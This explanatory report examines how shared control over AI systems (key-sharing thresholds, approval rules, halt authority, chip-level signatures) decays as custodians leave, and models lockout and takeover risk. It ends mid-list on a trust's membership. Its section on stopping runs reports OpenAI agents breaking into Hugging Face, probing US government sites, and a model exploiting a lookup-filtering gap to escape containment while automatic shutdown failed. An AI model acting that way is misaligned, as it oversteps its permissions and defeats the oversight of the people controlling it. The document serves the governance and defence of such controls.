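# How shared control over powerful AI systems decays as custodians leave or defect

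## What is multi-party control, and how can it fail?

Multi-party control is any arrangement in which no one can carry out a given act alone. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and companies for large payments. In AI, such acts include opening a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy can run), starting a risky training run, and halting a run or a release.

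A custodian is a person or body whose consent, key or vote counts toward a decision. The quorum is the smallest number of custodians who can act together. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n custodians are enough, so a 3-of-7 rule lets any three of the seven act even if the other four object. The written rule can stay the same for years while the people who serve as custodians retire, lose their keys, or come to fear or depend on their employer. The resulting damage depends partly on what enforces the rule.

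### Four forms

The two-person rule forbids anyone to perform a given act alone. In a US Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers check an incoming order against a code in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. They then turn two launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The locks and the distance between the slots prevent one officer from launching alone, whether by mistake or out of malice, but they do not stop two officers who agree to break the rules. Many two-person rules have no physical enforcement and depend entirely on people's habit of waiting for the second person.

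A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed meeting at which people make or use a protected key. It is meant to prevent anyone from secretly copying or replacing the key. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on who holds the decryption keys in electronic elections, describes a ceremony at the Belgian university UCLouvain. The organisers gave the custodians laptops without hard disks or network interfaces and started them from CDs. A short program generated the keys, and the custodians saved them on USB sticks. The organisers then destroyed the CDs, and each custodian compared the public key on the election site with their own copy. Outside experts oversaw the process, which was necessary because a ceremony protects a key only if someone in the room knows the script well enough to object when others depart from it. More elaborate ceremonies add a vault, a notary and cameras, but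 they still rely mostly on habit to enforce the script.

Threshold cryptography divides a secret key into pieces called shares, one for each custodian, so that any k custodians can use the key together and any smaller group cannot. This limit is mathematical and does not depend on guards, so a thief who steals fewer than k shares still cannot use the key.

In a board vote, a company's directors decide by a majority, or by a larger fraction if the company's rules require it. The law enforces this requirement, which prevents one executive from committing the whole company. But a vote does not physically stop an engineer with the right password from starting a run that the board has forbidden, and the remedy, a dismissal or a lawsuit, comes afterwards. Board control is still easier to repair than cryptographic control, because shareholders can usually fill an empty seat, while nobody can replace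 a missing key share.

### How k-of-n works

Padlocks can enforce a k-of-n rule, but only for small groups. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys, one for each group of five that excludes them.

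Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. For a quorum of two, the curve is a straight line, which takes two points to determine. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each custodian receives the height at some other x as a share.

Take three custodians, any two of whom should be enough, and let the secret be 7. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2 and −8 becomes 3. Whoever sets up the scheme (cryptographers call this person the dealer) picks the slope at random from the numbers 0 to 10. Suppose it comes out as 3. The line is then 7 + 3x, and the shares are:

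- at x = 1, 7 + 3 = 10
- at x = 2, 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- at x = 3, 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

Now custodians 1 and 2 meet. Their line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and the secret, the value at x = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7. Custodians 2 and 3 get the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives them 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Custodians 1 and 3 see a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

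Custodian 1 alone knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on up to a secret of 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. The custodian's share therefore reveals nothing about the secret, even with a faster computer. This secrecy depends on using remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, custodian 2 would hold 13, which is the secret plus twice a whole number, and could conclude that the secret is odd.

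A quorum of three custodians needs a parabola, a quorum of four needs a cubic, and a quorum of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1 with random coefficients. Shamir showed that k shares always recover the secret and that k − 1 shares leave it completely undetermined, provided that the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than both the secret and n. Real keys need a prime far larger than 11, because anyone could guess a secret that has only eleven possible values.

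The basic scheme briefly puts the whole key in one place each time it is used. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine accepts the magnetic cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signature key from them, signs, and destroys the key. Somebody who has tampered with the machine could keep a copy. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a review for the US standards agency NIST, explains how later schemes avoid this. In a common type of digital signature, the private key is a number d, and signing a message m means raising m to the power d in modular arithmetic. A dealer can split d into three numbers that add up to d. Each custodian raises m to their own number, and somebody multiplies the three results together. Multiplying powers of m adds their exponents, so the product is m to the power d, which is a valid signature, and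 nobody has had to rebuild d.

Standards for such schemes are still some way off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers in January to submit designs for public study, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for the end of September and October.

This mathematics doesn't depend on who holds the shares. Shamir pointed out that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. Under a threshold of three, the president could then sign alone. Even if three different people hold the three shares, they may not judge independently.

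### Lockout and takeover

Multi-party control fails in two opposite ways. In a lockout, too few custodians remain able or willing to act, so the group cannot act even when everybody wants it to. In a takeover, one person or faction can assemble a quorum without the others' real consent.

Under a k-of-n rule, a takeover requires control of k custodians, and a lockout occurs once n − k + 1 custodians are unavailable. For five custodians, the numbers are as follows.

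| Rule | Custodians an attacker must control | Losses that cause a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, which is six here. Raising k by one means an attacker must win over one more custodian, but the group can survive one fewer absence. Shamir suggested setting n to 2k − 1, which is the middle row. A 3-of-5 group survives the destruction of any two shares and the theft of any two.

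Adding custodians lets a system tolerate more leaked shares and more absences, but it also gives an attacker more people and machines to target. Brandão and colleagues note that, with a low threshold, this can make a key easier to steal than if it had stayed in one place. They also warn that a higher threshold does not necessarily mean better security. With their three-part signature, the key stays secret even if two of the three shares leak, but one absent custodian stops all signing. A custodian who returns a wrong result can also spoil the signature unless someone checks the pieces.

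In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main scholarly body in the field, experienced the failure shown in the bottom row of the table. Counting the votes in its online election required keys from all three custodians, and one of them, the cryptographer Moti Yung, lost his. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that recovering the result was technically impossible, in a statement that Gutmann (2025) reposted to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. According to *WTF*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, the association had apparently thought collusion a much greater danger than locking itself out. It voided the election and chose a 2-of-3 rule for the rerun (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The new rule works even if one key is lost, but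 it also lets any two custodians decrypt the votes together, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

The association made its trade in public, but Benaloh and colleagues describe how organisers can make the same trade out of sight. They argue that when a custodian loses a key and the count fails, the public will blame the organiser and the technology supplier more than the volunteer. Both therefore have a strong incentive to hold copies of every key so that they can recover from somebody's mistake, even if they have no wish to spy on anyone. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, election staff used a threshold scheme that could already tolerate missing custodians, but they still exported the keys to thumb drives and put them in the same safe as the custodians' devices. The election administrator, whom the custodians were there to check, controlled the safe. The stakes were low because the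 election had only 113 ballots, but the rule requiring several custodians offered almost no protection against the administrator.

### What makes a custodian count

The table treats each custodian as one unit. A real person is worth one unit only while reachable, informed, willing and independent.

A custodian is reachable if they can be found in time and still have a working share. This condition is the easiest to check, and it is the one that failed in the cryptographers' election.

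An informed custodian understands what the act is and what it would do. Benaloh and colleagues found this rare in elections, where custodians often become "automata who just push the buttons they are told to". If an authority asked for a few extra decryptions, they think it unlikely that anyone would notice. They propose giving the job to tamper-resistant hardware, which would decrypt whatever the administrator submitted but publish a signed record of each operation. This relies on detecting misuse instead of preventing it. That may be acceptable where custodians would never have refused anything, but it would do little to protect model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

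A willing custodian is prepared to say yes or no on the merits and to live with the consequences. A custodian is independent if neither the party under scrutiny nor another custodian controls their judgement or equipment. Much of the benefit of a high threshold depends on independence. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting any given custodian. If the three custodians in a 3-of-3 group are truly separate, the chance of corrupting all of them is one in a thousand. If all three run the same software and the attack targets that software, the chance is one in ten again. Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system for Swiss elections, spreads its four keys over four machines with different operating systems, so one operating-system flaw should not expose them all. However, the teams in charge of those machines all appear to answer to Swiss Post. The human independence comes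 mainly from the cantons, which generate additional keys themselves.

Turnover, fear and capture undermine different conditions. Turnover removes reachability, and often knowledge too, because a successor inherits the share without the history. As Shamir observed, a leaver's share is gone only if the leaver has made it inaccessible even to themselves. Otherwise, the group has to change everyone's shares. If two members of a 3-of-5 group leave and keep their shares, the remaining three must be unanimous, so losing one more causes a lockout. The two leavers also need only one insider to form a quorum.

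Fear takes away willingness. A custodian who fears blame may refuse to take part, which helps cause a lockout. One who fears the boss may approve whatever the boss wants, which is a step toward a takeover. Capture, the loss of a custodian's independence to the party they are supposed to check, is harder to detect than either. A captured custodian still answers calls, understands the case and votes on time, so a test of attendance and training would not reveal the problem.

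### Permission to act and permission to stop

If an action needs k of n custodians, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by doing nothing. Shamir saw this as an advantage, because a suitable choice of k and n lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it. He also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

Custodians can block an act by withholding approval only before it begins. If a missile's launch officers disappear, the missile stays where it is, but if the people with power to halt a training run disappear, the run continues. Suppose a company requires four of five custodians to agree both to start a risky run and to halt one. Two absent or frightened custodians can then prevent a start, as the company intended, but they can also prevent a halt. Lowering the halting threshold to one would fix this but create a smaller problem, because a single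 custodian with a grudge could then hold up the whole company. Starting and stopping therefore need separate thresholds, each based on a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

Control over access to the weights and halt authority (the recognised power to stop a training run, an internal use or a release) are also enforced differently. A custodian can keep encrypted weights closed by withholding a share. Once a quorum has opened the weights and a machine has loaded them, withholding the share has no effect. Stopping the machine then requires someone with access to it and a recognised right to give the order. Unless the system has a technical control that cuts off a run when custodians stop renewing their consent, halt authority depends on law and habit.

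## Where do AI companies share control today?

AI companies have introduced shared control over opening model weights, stopping a run and starting one. Company software enforces the rules on weights and some of the rules on stopping. The rules on starting a run still depend on managers following policy, although researchers have proposed chips that would not run a large job without several signatures. Most custodians work for the company they are meant to restrain.

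### Access to model weights

In a 2023 post on security, Anthropic argued for shared control over model weights. It called "two-party control" necessary for every system that companies use to develop, train, host or deploy their most advanced models. Under this design, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way to guard against insiders, and argued that small labs could too. Anthropic was still introducing the controls itself when it published the post.

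This is a 2-of-n rule in which n is everyone who may make or approve a request. Departures do little damage because no approver holds an irreplaceable share of a key. When one resigns, the company closes that person's account and opens one for a replacement. A takeover is easier than a lockout, since a dishonest engineer needs only one corrupt or careless approver. If the engineer can choose whom to ask, the rule can weaken as the company grows and adds approvers, even though every request still needs two people. For example, if one approver in a hundred would let a bad request through, a pool of ten has about a one-in-ten chance of containing such a person, while a pool of three hundred probably contains about three.

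*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a company's model weights. It defines five security levels, based on the strongest attacker the company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
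| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

Nevo and colleagues also advised companies to give fewer people access to model weights and to keep the weights on fewer systems. When fewer people have access, a dishonest engineer has fewer potential accomplices.

By May 2025, Anthropic required two-party authorization for access to model weights. It listed this among more than 100 controls in its ASL-3 standard, a tier of safeguards it wrote for its more dangerous models, which is separate from RAND's SL3. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this should slow a theft even if two insiders collude. In the accompanying report, Anthropic conceded that its first implementation would "almost certainly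 not be perfect".

The standard left out an important group of insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, quotes the company's definitions. Anthropic promised robust controls against insiders who had no access to systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had standing access or could request temporary access. Anyone who can make a request under the two-party rule is therefore a sophisticated insider. The rule applied to these people, but Anthropic did not promise that it would hold if they turned against the company.

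Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now requires its security to cover insider threats, and it recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from everyone up to and including the chief executive, naming RAND's SL4 security level. The recommendation is weaker than a promise about Anthropic's own systems, but it addresses a weakness of two-party rules inside a company, because a chief executive can usually dismiss both parties.

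OpenAI has published less about its approvers. In May, it released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists "multi-party approval" in brackets as one example of an access control on unreleased weights, alongside multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. The phrase could describe approval by two engineers on the same team or by five executives in different departments.

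The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations indicate which attackers the company hopes to stop, but not how many people must approve access.

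### Stopping a run

OpenAI has explained how it stops models in more detail than how it guards their weights. In OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

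1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it detects a possible problem, it either raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission, sees that it has ended and refuses.

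The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually make stops immediate.

An automated monitor can therefore trigger a halt without waiting for any person. The clearest public account of how people make that decision is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which predates the announcement of Control Room. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI does not explain whether one team may pause a run over the others' objections, or whose view prevails if the research team calls an alarm false and the safety team disagrees.

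If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it governs until the service returns, as 凤凰网 reports. An employee who disabled it would therefore stop the research rather than free a model from control. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for emergencies.

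OpenAI used its halt authority on a large scale twice in 2026 before it announced Control Room. The first pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in its safety rules. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that it had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Staff reviewed other work job by job, and many Astra jobs stayed paused until they met new security requirements.

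The September pause followed a failure of the automatic shutdown. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

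OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The pause ended on October 1, but OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new training run instead.

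The two pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leadership will accept delay and expense to stop, but weaker evidence that the company can stop a particular run quickly. In its August post, OpenAI wrote only that the teams were "expected to pause the activity". In early September, Fortune (2026) described an automatic pause for any alert that staff could not resolve in 30 minutes, and reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. On September 20 the automatic stop did not work, and the run continued until somebody with the necessary access intervened.

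It is also unclear who ordered the pauses. OpenAI's August post gave reasons for them but did not name the person or body that made the decision. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised on the company's behalf that "we will slow or stop" systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but did not say who decides. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the pauses needed several people's consent or one executive's instruction, or who could have ended them early. The chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee told reporters that the committee could request delays to releases, but declined to say whether it had ever had to halt one (Fortune, 2025).

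A company can also withdraw a promise to pause training. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Approving a run

Under an older version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisers are not custodians, because leadership can go ahead without their agreement.

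On September 28, 2026, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines that come closer to a real quorum. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company calls the guidelines initial and expects them to change.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews reinforcement learning runs on frontier models. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team prepares a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes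 to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting this process into practice when it published the guidelines.

If those three are the only reviewers, this is a 3-of-3 rule: all of them must approve a run before it starts. Such a rule makes sense if wrongly starting a run is worse than wrongly blocking one, but a single vacant post could hold up the company's research. 卜 does not report whether a missing reviewer counts as a refusal, whether a deputy may step in, or whether the other two can proceed alone.

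Since the vetoes belong to jobs, succession is simple. A new chief scientist gets the veto with the post, and nobody has to recover a key from the previous one. But whoever appoints the chief scientist also chooses a custodian, and all three reviewers may depend on the same chief executive for their jobs.

OpenAI has added some incentives for this group and some checks on it. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors are to have enough access to verify it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, staff must immediately start carrying out the plan to pause every related run.

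The guidelines also require an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜. That rule alone might not have stopped the September 20 run, because a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The August rule was stricter on this point, since it required staff to establish that the alarm was false.

### What the companies do not publish

An outsider can't judge how long a shared-control system will last without knowing how many custodians there are, how long they serve and how the company replaces them. OpenAI's governance framework gives none of these facts about its approvers for model weights. Anthropic's 2023 post sets the number of people per request at two, but omits how many employees may approve requests, how long they keep that power and who chooses their successors. OpenAI has named three teams for halts without giving their size or a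 rule for settling disagreements. Only OpenAI's guidelines for training runs identify custodians by job title.

Companies have a good reason not to name the people who can unlock a model's weights, since a list would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten them. But a company could publish how many custodians it has, how long they usually serve and how it replaces them without naming anyone. Outsiders could then estimate how many departures the arrangement could survive.

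Material updates to OpenAI's governance framework go to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and the company promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. This promise applies to changes in the written framework. If every approver left and the company replaced them all with the chief executive's closest allies, the text could stay the same and OpenAI would have nothing to publish.

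### Chips that check signatures

Some researchers want to enforce shared control through the chips instead of relying on the company. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested requiring several parties to approve risky training runs before they begin. They compared this to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and warned that it could also block desirable AI development.

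Belfield, one of the paper's co-authors, described institutions in 2025 that could plausibly serve as signers. National regulators would approve large runs in advance, and an international agency would check the regulators.

Suppose a company, its national regulator and an independent safety institute must all approve any large run. Signing could work as follows:

1. The company writes a description of the job, including the training code, the chips it will use and the maximum amount of computation. A standard formula turns this into a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the description.
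2. Each party examines the job and signs the hash with its own private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make it.
3. The company sends the description and the three signatures to the chips. A protected processor on each chip stores the parties' public keys. It recalculates the hash and checks the signatures.
4. If all three are valid, the processor permits that job up to the approved amount of computation. Otherwise, it allows only small jobs, for example by limiting how many chips can work together.
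5. When the job has used up its allowance, the chips stop until they receive a new set of signatures. Each permit carries a number that works only once, so the company cannot reuse an old one.

The limit on linked chips prevents the company from splitting one large run into many small jobs that need no permission. The allowance lets the signers stop a run after it has started. If a run lasts a hundred days and each permit covers a tenth of it, the signers must renew their consent about every ten days. Any one of them can end the run by not signing, although the chips may continue for up to ten days. Shorter permits would allow a faster stop but require the signers to be available more often.

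A 3-of-3 rule on chips would also let one lost key block every large run, the same weakness that ruined the cryptographers' election. The parties would then need to put a new public key on every chip. If that update required all three old signatures, they couldn't make it without the lost key. If the chip manufacturer could authorise the update alone, it could install three keys of its own and approve any run. A workable design therefore needs a separate quorum for replacing signers, and the members of that quorum will eventually need replacing too.

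The most detailed hardware proposal is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues. They would attach a processor to each AI chip to monitor its use and enforce rules, which could change after installation. They would enclose the chip and processor in a casing that protects against tampering, and make the design open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

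Modern data-centre chips already have some of the features that a training permit needs. They can reject basic control software that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and some can prove to a distant computer which software they are running. These features normally rely on one signer, the manufacturer, but a permit needs several signers who may distrust one another.

The casing is harder to build. It would have to disable the chip when someone opened it, but not react to heat, vibration or ordinary repairs. It would also have to withstand years of well-funded attacks, because a company that wanted to evade the rule would have the chips in its own building. Petrie and colleagues themselves called the system technically challenging. Even if manufacturers began selling it, the rule would not cover chips that companies already own, so a company could avoid the signers for as long as its older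 chips were powerful enough for the run it wanted.

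## How fast do departures break a quorum?

If nobody replaces the custodians who leave, a rough estimate of how long the group can keep working requires four numbers: the number of custodians, the quorum, the rate at which people leave, and the time since the group last filled its vacancies. The estimate suggests that some common quorum rules fail within a few years at ordinary rates of turnover.

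### A model without replacements

Suppose that every custodian has the same constant chance of leaving, that no departure makes another more likely, and that nobody fills the empty places. Leaving here includes resigning, dying and losing one's key, because in each case the group can no longer use that share. If the yearly rate is r, the chance that a particular custodian is still available after t years is

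p = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 10% a year, p after five years is e^(−0.5), or 0.607. (The rate applies continuously to whoever remains, so about 9.5% of custodians leave in the first year, not quite 10%.)

Lockout occurs when fewer than k of the n custodians remain. The chance that exactly i of them remain is

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. This is the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of i heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance of lockout is the sum of these terms from i = 0 to i = k − 1.

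A 3-of-3 group needs everyone. The chance that all three stay for five years is 0.607³, or 22%, so the chance of lockout is 78%. A 3-of-7 group fails only if two or fewer remain:

- nobody remains: 0.393^7 = 0.001
- one remains: 7 × 0.607 × 0.393^6 = 0.016
- two remain: 21 × 0.607² × 0.393^5 = 0.073

These add up to a 9% chance of lockout. For a 5-of-7 group, the same sum has five terms, from nobody remaining to four remaining, and comes to 57%.

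Average waiting times show the same pattern. If seven custodians each leave at a 10% annual rate, the first departure comes after an average of 1/(7 × 0.1) years, or about 1.4. With six custodians left, the next departure takes another 1.7 years, and the following gaps are 2.0, 2.5 and 3.3 years. A 5-of-7 group is therefore locked out at the third departure, after 5.1 years on average. A 3-of-7 group lasts until the fifth departure, after 10.9 years, and a 3-of-3 group only until the first, after 3.3 years.

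Replacing custodians who leave greatly lowers these risks, because t is the time since the group was last at full strength. If a 3-of-7 group fills its vacancies at the end of every year, its five-year risk of lockout falls from 9% to less than 0.1%. For a 5-of-7 group, the risk falls from 57% to about 11%.

### Former custodians with old shares

The 57% chance that a 5-of-7 group is locked out after five years is also the chance that former custodians of a 3-of-7 group can use the key without the consent of anyone still in office, if everyone who leaves keeps a copy of their share. Both outcomes require at least three of the seven custodians to have left. The 3-of-7 group might not notice anything wrong, because after three departures it still has four working custodians, one more than it needs.

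The table gives both risks after five years at the 10% rate.

| Rule | Chance of lockout | Chance that leavers alone could form a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 78% | 6% |
| 3-of-7 | 9% | 57% |
| 4-of-7 | 28% | 28% |
| 5-of-7 | 57% | 9% |

With seven custodians, changing the threshold lowers the risk in one column only by raising it in the other. The right-hand column leaves out groups that include both leavers and serving custodians. Two leavers and one serving custodian could use a 3-of-7 key, and the chance that at least two people have left after five years is 83%.

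Filling vacancies does not help and can make this problem worse. If each newcomer receives a new share of the same secret, former custodians accumulate more and more usable shares. When all seven seats are kept full, the chance that at least three custodians leave within five years is 68%, compared with 57% without replacements. To reduce the risk, the group has to make the old shares useless by issuing new ones that do not combine with them.

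The right-hand column is a worst case, since many departing custodians will hand over or destroy what they hold. If half of them do, the 57% falls to about 14%. The column also applies only to secrets that people can copy, so it doesn't cover boards and two-party approval systems, which still face the lockout risk.

### How long root-key custodians stay

A 10% rate is convenient for arithmetic, but few groups publish enough about their custodians to check it. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the internet's root key, is an exception. Computers use this key to check that answers from the internet's address book are authentic. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held one of the 21 custodian seats since mid-2010. Fourteen seats belong to officers who help operate the key, and seven to people who hold shares needed to recover it.

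Nineteen people left these 21 seats in the roughly 16.4 years to November 2026. That is 19 departures in 344 seat-years, an average of about 5.5% a year. At that rate, the model's five-year chance of lockout falls from 9% to about 1% for a 3-of-7 group, and from 57% to 22% for a 5-of-7 group.

That average covers a large rise in the departure rate, from roughly 2.3% a year up to the end of 2020 to 11% a year afterwards. Five of the 19 left before 2021 and 14 left from 2021 on, whereas a constant rate would have put about seven departures in the later period. Someone who used turnover measured in 2020 to plan a 5-of-7 group would have expected a 3% chance of lockout over the next five years, but the chance at the rate that followed was 65%.

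Tenure probably explains much of the change. Twelve of the 14 people who left later had served since 2010 and left after 11 to 15 years. Four of the original 21 still hold their seats. People who start together may tire, retire or change careers at about the same time, so a group can look stable for a decade and then lose most of its founders quickly.

The extreme case is IANA's eastern facility, where all seven officers' seats changed hands between 2022 and 2025. Under the model, the chance of seven such departures in four years at the average rate is about one in 85,000. Choosing the most striking group and years after the fact exaggerates how unlikely this was, but the turnover is still hard to reconcile with independent departures at a constant rate. IANA's list does not give reasons, and a planned rotation would produce the same pattern as a wave of retirements. Whatever the reason,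 a group that lost all seven members without replacing them could not have met any threshold. IANA did replace them, and it now also has 12 backup representatives.

### Turnover at AI companies

No AI company publishes a comparable list of the people who approve access to model weights or can halt a run. The best substitutes are figures on staff and on one governing body, and most of these suggest faster turnover than the average among the root key's custodians.

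The investment firm SignalFire found that 80% of people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people leave at a constant rate, that rate is about 11% a year at Anthropic and 20% at OpenAI. The next table puts these rates into the model.

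| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Five-year lockout, 3-of-7 | Five-year lockout, 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key, 2010–2026 | 5.5% | 1% | 22% |
| Root key, from 2021 | 11% | 13% | 65% |
| Anthropic staff | 11% | 13% | 64% |
| Google DeepMind staff | 12% | 17% | 71% |
| OpenAI staff | 20% | 49% | 93% |

These figures cover recent hires in general. A company would presumably choose more senior people as custodians, and they may stay longer, so the staff rows could be too pessimistic.

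The team behind AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provides a check over a full five years. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote its 2021 paper have since left the company, according to an analysis by the data firm Zeki reported in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. That is 45%, slightly more than the 39% the model predicts at a 10% rate. If DeepMind had picked seven of the 29 at random as custodians in 2021 and never replaced them, there would be a 71% chance that a 5-of-7 rule had failed by now, and a 12% chance that a 3-of-7 rule had.

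Counting only resignations also understates how many custodians are lost when the role is tied to a particular team. DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other work in the year before July 2026. They still worked for Alphabet, but anyone whose authority came from the old project might have lost that authority.

The figures for safety staff are worse, though they are weaker evidence because they come from one critic's count at one company in a turbulent year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work) remained at the company, and most of the departures he described had happened within that year (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Had seven of the 30 been custodians under a 5-of-7 rule,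 the chance of lockout by August would have been about 74%. A safety arrangement has to work in turbulent years, because that is when people are most likely to disagree about stopping.

Many people who leave go to competitors, so an old share that nobody cancelled could easily end up with a rival's employee. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

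Fast hiring gives a company many possible replacements, but not experienced ones. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. At that pace, at least 60% of the staff at the end of a year joined during that year. A company could fill every vacancy among its approvers within a week and still have few people who remember why an earlier run was stopped.

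Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to elect a majority of the company's board, publishes its membership, so its turnover can be counted directly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named five founding trustees in 2023. The departures since then are:

- Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of RAND, which he ran.
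- Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute.
- Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson finished their terms in January 2026.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined that same month, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive.

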